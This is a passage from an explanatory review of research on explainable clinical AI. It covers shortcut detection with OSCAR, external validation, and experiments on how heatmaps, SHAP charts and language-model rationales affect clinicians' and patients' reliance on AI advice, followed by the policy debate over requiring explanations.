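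Two models may have similar rankings simply because both use the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore uses the balanced model's ranking to predict each of the other two, and keeps only what is left over. If *e*(suspect) and *e*(sex) are these leftovers, the result is

*ρ* = correlation between *e*(suspect) and *e*(sex)

A high value means that the suspect model gives extra weight to the same regions as the model that predicts sex.

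Achara and colleagues tested this on a deliberately biased set of 10,000 chest radiographs. Nearly all the women had fluid around the lungs and nearly all the men did not, with 50 exceptions. For two types of network and several ways of dividing the image, *ρ* was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the training data. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, *ρ* was 0.89. The pattern on the chest radiographs suggested a cue spread over the image, possibly the shadow of breast tissue. A radiologist would be unlikely to recognise such a cue as a shortcut from one heatmap.

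OSCAR still needs someone to name the suspected trait, such as sex, hospital or scanner, and supply labels for it. It also assumes that patients are in roughly the same position in every image, and faults in the heatmap method can affect its results. A high correlation is a reason to investigate, for example by comparing the model's accuracy for men and women with the same diagnosis.

### Testing at other hospitals

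Tests on outside patients, or sometimes just on later patients at the same institution, can reveal a problem even if nobody has thought of a particular cue. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on its original collection and 0.67 on another from the same institution, gathered over a partly later period. Such a drop could come from a shortcut or from changes in the patients, the disease or the labels, so developers have to investigate further.

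Relabelling the outside patients can narrow down the cause. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes models that were trained on a British collection and tested on patients from an independent hospital trust in Leeds and from Spain. In one version of the Leeds data, other kinds of pneumonia also count as positive. If a COVID-19 model does better on this version than on the original, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general.

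Even when a model has a good AUROC elsewhere, hospitals need to check how many patients it detects at the threshold they plan to use, as the missed oedema at Stanford shows. Some shortcuts also work across hospitals. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains may do just as well at a second hospital, because doctors there use drains too. To find that shortcut, the hospital has to test the model separately on patients without a drain. Someone has to label which patients have drains, but the test doesn't require a heatmap.

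## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation that fails to expose a model's faults might still help a clinician make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving clinicians AI advice with different explanations, or with none, and comparing their decisions. The results conflict, partly because researchers measure helpfulness in different ways.

### Accuracy, reliance, confidence and trust

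Accuracy is the share of cases a clinician gets right. Reliance is how often the clinician follows the AI's advice, and it means little unless researchers count correct and incorrect advice separately. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance, or automation bias, is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Confidence is how sure clinicians are of their own diagnosis. Stated trust is how they rate the AI on a questionnaire.

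If an explanation makes doctors agree more often with a model's advice about whether a finding is present, regardless of whether that advice is correct, it can improve their decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agree with right advice | 80% | 90% |
| Doctors agree with wrong advice | 50% | 70% |
| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 78% |
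| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time | 68% | 66% |

The explanation increases over-reliance by 20 percentage points with either model, but it improves accuracy with the better model and reduces accuracy with the worse one. Accuracy would not change with a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Reporting only accuracy can therefore hide a serious increase in over-reliance when the advice is usually right.

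Stated trust is a poor substitute for either measure. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Yet trust is much easier to measure than over-reliance. Of the 51 imaging studies covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 33 measured trust or confidence directly, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect.

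Clinicians may not base their trust on the explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They showed each clinician two lists of reasons for the same alert, made by different methods. For one patient, only one of the lists included the vital sign that had triggered the alert. Such conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most while getting to know a tool. But all the alerts in the exercise were correct, so the interviews can't show how the clinicians would have used the reasons to catch a false one.

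### A heatmap over the bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

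The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

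The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or may have prevented more than half of the harm from the biased model. Even with a benefit of 7.2 points, the clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than with no AI. With the accurate model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence of a benefit.

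According to The Hospitalist, the biased model did harm mainly by reducing specificity, leading clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the heatmaps obviously faulty, colouring only parts of the radiograph unrelated to the disease, and had expected clinicians to notice.

This test was easier than what clinicians would face in a hospital. In Chapagai and colleagues' three-hospital study, wrong predictions rarely came with strange heatmaps, so a clinician would usually have had much less to notice. A clinician who sees that the colour is in the wrong place must also know that it is supposed to mark what the model used, and conclude that the prediction deserves less weight. Someone who thinks of the heatmap as decoration, or assumes that the model has found something subtle in the bones, will not draw that conclusion.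 The participants answered an online survey, with no patient at risk. They treat patients and do not specialise in reading radiographs, so radiologists might have done better.

Heatmaps added little even when the model's advice was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, much like the small gain from explanations among the sonographers described earlier. In another experiment, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic performance but had no significant effect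 on trust.

### Boxes or example images

In 2024 Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining AI advice about chest radiographs. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises the experiment. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 clinicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases with advice from an AI assistant called ChestAId, which they could accept, change or reject. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own.

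ChestAId was a simulated model. The researchers decided what it would advise, and three expert radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images. The experiment therefore tests how to present an explanation and gives no evidence about any heatmap algorithm. A radiologist's box is far more accurate than most heatmaps, as the hit rates for Grad-CAM showed.

Each participant received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Which cases had the wrong advice varied at random.

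| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The wrong advice had a much larger effect than the type of explanation. For a radiograph showing a collapsed right lung, 97% of participants in both groups got the diagnosis right when the advice was correct, but only 26% to 27% did when the advice was pneumonia. Participants saw the same image and received correct or incorrect advice at random, so the advice almost certainly caused the difference.

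Clinicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with example images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes, but this difference was not significant. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment does not settle whether boxes increase diagnostic errors when the advice is wrong.

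Participants who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", which they define as relying on advice without verifying it. A box may save time because it points to one spot, while an example image requires comparing two whole radiographs. Faster agreement helps when the advice is right, but it leaves less time to notice a mistake.

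Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on the physicians' reported confidence in their diagnoses or on how useful they said they found the advice. A hospital that tried both displays and surveyed its staff might have concluded that the choice made no difference.

The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type was better than none.

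### SHAP with and without a clinical interpretation

Experiments on feature-influence explanations often measure whether clinicians accept the advice instead of whether their decisions are accurate. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three displays on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. One display gave only the model's result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added the chart and a clinical interpretation. The clinicians decided each case before and after seeing the advice.

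The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (AI's advice − first decision)

If a surgeon first plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 4 and settles on 3, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
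|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score, all clinicians (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with a clinical interpretation, and their trust and satisfaction followed the same pattern. Among clinicians in surgical departments, however, the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant.

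The weight of advice doesn't take into account whether the decision is correct. If 2 units was right and the model recommended 4, the surgeon who moved to 3 made a worse decision but still counts as having accepted more advice. The experiment therefore supports the clinical interpretation as a way to get advice accepted, but a hospital would need to know how often the advice is right before calling that an improvement.

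The interpretation may also have been persuasive for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a sentence explaining why low haemoglobin calls for a transfusion adds medical knowledge that is true or false regardless of what the model computed. In the invented diabetes example, where SHAP showed a high BMI lowering the risk, a fluent writer could probably have found a medical reason for that too.

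### Written reasons

Language models can write a whole argument for a diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

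The table shows the radiologists' gains over the control group, in percentage points. The last column covers cases where both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 80.0% |
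| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the written reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. If so, the step-by-step group should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than the group with brief answers, but the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often.

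Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, rather than 15. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so following it more closely would have helped them whatever the explanation. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the model was equally accurate in every format, the benefit of the step-by-step format was no longer significant, though they point out that this removes the cases where the formats differed most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the brief answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from showing radiologists the reasoning.

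Radiologists shown a ranked list of five diagnoses adopted the first one 80% of the time when both it and the explanation were wrong, even though the list offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. But the figures for wrong advice come from few cases, since the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 in each format.

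### A sound explanation for wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the quality of the explanation from the correctness of the advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 radiographs, 20 with advice alone and 20 each with advice plus a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports. Unlike the boxes in Prinster and colleagues' experiment, all the explanations came from a real model, and the researchers arranged for it to be right on 70% of the cases.

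Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. An explanation can score well even when the advice is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow in the right place but the model has named the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues give the four combinations these names:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Convincing | Misleading |
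| Explanation mostly incorrect | Confusing | Revealing |

Across all cases, no type of explanation significantly changed accuracy, because gains in some combinations of explanation and advice cancelled out losses in others. When the explanation and advice were both good (convincing) or both bad (revealing), participants who saw a heatmap and text together were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw neither. When one was good and the other bad, heatmaps alone reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

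The written explanations caused the most over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When wrong advice came with a mostly correct text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when it came with no explanation. They still liked the text best and ranked the heatmaps last, on average just below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although both models' advice was equally accurate.

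These results are less favourable to text than Spitzer and colleagues', but the experiments differed. Kayser and colleagues used short statements in the style of a radiology report, while Spitzer and colleagues used step-by-step arguments that averaged 189 words. Spitzer and colleagues' participants were radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and they had to name a diagnosis themselves instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one.

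Kayser and colleagues' four combinations also show why a more faithful heatmap might not improve decisions. If a model finds a real patch of pneumonia but calls it bleeding, a faithful heatmap will mark the patch, and a doctor who sees a real abnormality highlighted may be more inclined to accept the wrong diagnosis. A faithful heatmap helps the doctor only if the model's wrong answers come from evidence the doctor can see is wrong, such as a hospital's marker.

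The average effect of zero depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers chose so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. The same heatmaps could improve accuracy in a hospital where explanations were mostly good when the advice was right and mostly bad when it was wrong, but reduce it where good explanations often accompanied wrong advice.

### Why the results diverge

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, 13 of which tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives large and small effects equal weight and combines results from models of very different accuracy. As the first table in this section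 showed, the same change in behaviour can be good with one model and bad with another.

The clinician's expertise also matters. A beginner who is right 60% of the time will usually gain by copying a model that is right 80% of the time, but an expert who is right 90% of the time has little to gain and may do worse. Jackson and colleagues found that experts often accepted AI advice less readily than other clinicians, and that in two studies experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Experienced physicians also resisted wrong advice better in dermatology experiments cited by *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts.

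Expertise doesn't always make people indifferent to explanations, though. In the blood-product experiment, the senior faculty gave the least weight to unexplained advice, but their acceptance more than doubled when they saw the clinical interpretation. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists benefited more from boxes than from example images only when the tool reported low confidence in its advice. For the other physicians, boxes had this advantage only when the tool reported high confidence. The radiologists may have been especially sceptical of low-confidence advice supported only by a similar image, while the others may have been swayed by high-confidence advice with a precise box.

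Another factor is how much work it takes to check the advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly. A box around a suspected rib fracture makes checking easy because the doctor can look at that rib. With a SHAP value of +8 for heart rate, the doctor can check only whether the heart rate is correct. Explanations also take time to read. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the average decision took 36.0 seconds with advice alone and 43.1 seconds with a heatmap and text, about 20% longer. A doctor short of time may skip the check and feel reassured just because there is an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance to both time pressure and explanations that users find highly reassuring.

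Some designs make clinicians think before they accept advice. In the imaging review, both experiments that found a safety benefit used such a design. One deliberately added friction to using the AI, and the other showed contrasting explanations. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that such designs make software less pleasant to use, so a hospital's staff might dislike the version that protects patients best.

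### From vignettes to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and laboratories. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in routine care, only one followed clinicians over time, and 12 used simulated AI. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that studies typically included fewer than 25 clinicians.

The imaging review found only one study that gave clinicians explained predictions in real time during their normal work. In that study, 45 emergency department physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps from an accurate model, and they did not change their diagnoses. Experiments may exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of explanations because they show participants the advice and require a response to it, whereas a doctor at work who has already decided can ignore it.

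When an alert includes the model's top reasons, as COMPOSER's does, comparing care with and without the alert can't isolate the effect of those reasons. To measure that effect, a hospital would have to give all its clinicians the same predictions and randomly vary whether the reasons appeared.

Such a trial would need many patients to measure over-reliance. If a model is wrong for 10% of patients, a trial of 1,000 would include only 100 patients with wrong advice, or 50 in each group. If doctors followed the wrong advice for 25 of the 50 patients in the group without explanations and 30 of the 50 in the group with them, that difference could easily arise by chance. Researchers who use vignettes can include as much wrong advice as they need, but no hospital could deliberately give its doctors wrong advice about real patients.

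## How do patients and other lay users respond to explanations?

Doctors can check an explanation against years of training, but patients often have little other information to rely on. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting AI advice about skin photographs, first to the public and then to physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the experiments in August 2026.

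### Melanoma or mole?

The first experiment had 623 participants with no medical background. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, they judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model's advice was right for 10 photographs and wrong for 2.

One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The others saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or a rationale written by a language model. Half the participants judged each photograph before seeing any advice, so the researchers could measure how the advice changed their accuracy. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

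| Format | Advice right | Advice wrong | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 24.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 27.9 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | 34.5 |

All four formats significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no AI. The formats did not differ significantly from one another on right advice alone or on wrong advice alone. The only significant difference between them was in the distance (last column), which was 11.3 points greater with the rationale than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). This suggests that the rationale made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Neither the heatmap nor the similar images differed significantly from the prediction alone on this measure.

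If these effects stayed the same with other models, the rationale would lead to higher average accuracy than the bare prediction whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm over a mole. Nearly all the improvement came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, while the 0.5-point rise for melanomas was not significant.

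### A rationale for any answer

The written rationale came from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images, rather than from the model that made the prediction. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the predicted diagnosis and asked it for visible reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's calculations, so its text could match them only by chance. It got the same instructions when the diagnosis was wrong.

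In one case, the model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma. The rationale read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Irregular shape is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too. Xu and colleagues report that the rationales rarely contained invented signs but often included signs that were faint or only partly present. A dermatologist might notice this, but someone who learned the signs ten minutes earlier probably would not.

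Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, the rationale still raised accuracy about 11 points more than the heatmap and 9 points more than similar images. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was good, accuracy fell 12 points further with the rationale than with the heatmap. Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to their accuracy when a rationale accompanied wrong advice. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study, described earlier, also over-relied most on written explanations.

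### Physicians with a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with help from a list of 445 skin diseases. Four diseases made up most of the cases, and the model was right about 79% of the time.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with a rationale. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Their gain was largest in that format, but the differences between formats were not significant.

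Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted it. Accuracy is a weak test of resistance here, because physicians who start at 11.5% have little accuracy to lose, and switching from their own wrong diagnosis to the model's doesn't change their score. To show resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

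Another 320 people, all medical students, also did this task, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.04). However, this label has a similar weakness. Because the AI gave wrong advice on only two or three cases, a student who ignored it but did not know the diseases in those cases would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

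The rationale did have one benefit for physicians. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with the rationale the correlation was 0.49.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

The other half of the participants in each experiment saw the advice before making any judgement. They then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. People who see an answer first may anchor on it, meaning they look for reasons to agree and adjust too little. Someone who has already chosen an answer can compare it with the advice.

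The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points between the two groups of lay people and by 2 points between the two groups of physicians. Neither difference was significant. More people were deferential when the advice came first, by about 8 points among lay people and 19 points among physicians who saw a rationale, but these differences were not significant either after adjustment for other factors.

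The experiment's evidence for an effect of order is only suggestive, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes the effect as established. Still, asking for a first opinion takes a few seconds, and Zewe reports a suggestion that software should do this and then offer other conditions to consider.

Neither experiment can show how much medical training protects people, because the public chose between two answers while the physicians chose among hundreds. Twelve photographs per person are too few to measure an individual's habits. Participants knew nothing about the patient's age or history, and a single photograph can't show whether a mole has changed. They also weren't deciding about their own bodies, and someone frightened by a mole on their own arm might study an explanation more carefully or accept any reassuring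 answer.

### People with their own skin problems

Very few studies have involved actual patients. Even in one large trial, the 2,345 American participants assessed other people's cases and imagined the cases were their own. They had all looked for information about a skin concern in the past year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*.

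In *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, Sayres and Liu (2026) describe the results of a study of an AI tool developed by Google, where they both work. One group used ordinary web searches. Another saw three to seven conditions suggested by AI, with textbook images and descriptions. A third saw the same display, but dermatologists chose the conditions.

| | Web search | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
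|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition correctly | 8% | 23% | 36% |

Even with the dermatologists' list, most people did not name the condition correctly. Knowing the name also did little to help them decide what to do. They chose a suitable next step 60% of the time after a web search and 63.5% of the time with the dermatologists' list, while the AI list brought no significant improvement. They chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would 30% of the time with the AI list, compared with 27% after a web search.

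Sayres and Liu also describe a study of 110 people in California with skin problems of their own. The participants used a similar app in one of four languages, then immediately saw a clinician. They relied heavily on comparing their skin with the textbook images. More of them could name their condition after using the app, though most still could not. The clinicians found the app helpful in 92% of cases, partly because they and the patient could look at it together.

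A poster, *Bridging the Gap Between Community, Academia, and Industry*, reports on everyday users of an AI skin tool and may cover some of the same people. The share who felt comfortable naming their condition rose from 31% to 46%, but neither their concern nor their planned next steps changed significantly. Google Research's profile page *Rory Sayres* summarises a study in which 372 people searched for their own skin concern by text and by image. They were highly satisfied with both, but satisfaction does not show whether they found the right answer.

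None of these studies randomly assigned patients to see an explanation or not, so they can't show whether an explanation changes what patients do about their own illness.

### A cancer risk in numbers

A patient who receives a risk score has to interpret numbers instead of pictures. Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested explanations of QCancer, a formula that estimates a person's risk of cancer from symptoms and other facts, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about invented patients.

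The study compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method that resembles covering part of an image. The software replaced one of the patient's values with that of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, left the rest unchanged, and recorded how far the risk fell. SHAP used the same healthy person as its baseline but averaged over many combinations of values.

Joyce Acorn, an invented patient, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a 31.9% risk of stomach or gullet cancer. The last column shows that risk minus each occlusion score.

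| Feature | Occlusion score (points) | Risk with the healthy value |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 instead of 40 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 instead of 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The scores add up to 108 points, although the whole risk is only 31.9%, because the features strengthen one another's effects, as lactate and heart rate did in the sepsis example. Without difficulty swallowing, the formula would give almost no risk. But a patient who reads in the text version that "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%" could easily think that the symptom accounts for only about a third of the risk.

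Most participants could read the displays. At least 72% of the public and 86% of the students identified the most important feature for three or more of their four patients. Far fewer knew what the percentages meant. When asked to choose the correct definition from four options, both groups did about as well as guessing for SHAP. For occlusion, only the students did clearly better than guessing, with about 39% correct. One of the wrong options defined the percentage as the feature's share of the risk. Yet the public rated their understanding between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 10, depending on the display.

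Participants saw SHAP as a chart, and occlusion as either a chart or sentences. Comparing the two charts isolates the effect of content, and comparing the two occlusion versions isolates the effect of format. The table shows how ratings changed on the ten-point scales, with significant changes in bold.

| Change | Public, felt understanding | Public, trust | Students, felt understanding | Students, trust |
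|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content: from SHAP chart to occlusion chart | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | **+0.6** |
| Format: from occlusion chart to occlusion text | **+1.1** | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Members of the public felt that the same numbers were easier to understand in sentences than in a chart, but using a simpler method than SHAP in the same kind of chart made no difference. The students trusted the simpler method more and did not benefit from sentences. Rago and colleagues had no text version of SHAP because they could not find a readable wording that would describe it fairly, so nobody knows whether sentences would help with SHAP too. They also cite work by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations but often misread them.

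### What each display could tell a patient

A list of influential features can help patients correct errors in their data. Someone who has never smoked and sees "heavy smoking" on the list can have the record changed and the risk recalculated. The likely mistake is to read the list as advice. If Joyce Acorn stopped smoking today, her risk would not drop to 14.2%, because that figure is for a non-smoker and she has smoked heavily. Patients may make the same mistake with counterfactuals by taking the altered values as a treatment plan.

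Similar cases can show patients what a condition looks like on other people and which signs to watch for. But a similar appearance does not establish a diagnosis, and another person's outcome does not predict the patient's own. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, all three images had the diagnosis that the model had predicted, which is the kind of filtering described earlier. The Google app lists several conditions, which at least shows users that there are other possibilities.

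A heatmap could help a patient notice that the model responded to a plaster or a pen mark beside the mole. More often the colour will cover the mole itself, which the patient already knew was the subject. Patients may also think that red means danger, that the size of the coloured patch shows the size of a cancer, or that uncoloured skin is healthy. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment responded almost identically to advice with and without a heatmap, so they may have got very little from it.

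A written rationale is the easiest to understand, and it can give patients words for what they see. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good tool would help people arrive at the clinic with observations, uncertainties and questions instead of a verdict. GPT-4V was instructed to give only reasons in favour of the predicted diagnosis. Developers could start by also asking the language model for the signs that count against it, which would help patients.

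## Should clinical AI be required to explain itself?

Regulators could require every clinical AI system to explain its predictions, could require proof that a system works and leave explanations optional, or could approve only models that people can read. Researchers have defended each policy. They disagree mainly about explanations for a clinician deciding about one patient, and few object to developers using explanation methods to look for faults.

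### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that regulators should not require clinical AI to explain itself. An explanation helps a doctor only if the doctor can tell from it whether a prediction about a particular patient is sound. They argue that current methods are unlikely to make this possible. Thorough testing, on patients from the developer's own institution and from elsewhere, is a more direct way to find out whether a model is safe, so they conclude that developers should rely on it.

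For heatmaps, the claim about individual patients has held up well. In the three-hospital study described earlier, how concentrated a heatmap was on the chest hardly helped to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mostly to images, because a pixel, unlike a glucose value, means nothing by itself. A doctor who sees colour over a kidney can't know that the model recognised a kidney, but a doctor who learns that a glucose value drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible.

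This works for some errors. If a typing mistake turns a lactate of 1.8 into 18, a list with lactate at the top will lead the doctor to the mistake. It works less well when the value is correct and the doctor has to judge how the model used it. In the invented diabetes example, an accurate model gave a high BMI a negative score, and a doctor would have been wrong to reject the prediction for that reason.

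Testing has limits too. An AUROC describes a model's performance across a group of patients and can't identify which patient it will get wrong next. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. A model that relies on chest drains may also pass a test at a second hospital. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that shortcut through more careful testing rather than an explanation, which supports the case for testing.

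Even if testing is better, regulators could require both testing and explanations, and Cinà and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy. Opponents of a requirement must therefore also show that explanations have a drawback. The most obvious one is over-reliance, though the experiments with clinicians found it with some explanations and not others. Cinà and colleagues would address it by training users. They point out that researchers often misuse *p*-values, and that this is no reason to abandon significance tests. But they cite no experiment in which training reduced over-reliance.

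### A false sense of understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects that post hoc explanations give people a false sense of understanding. For example, a doctor who follows the simple model that LIME fits may wrongly feel that they understand the original model too. In the cancer-risk study described earlier, members of the public likewise overestimated how well they understood the scores.

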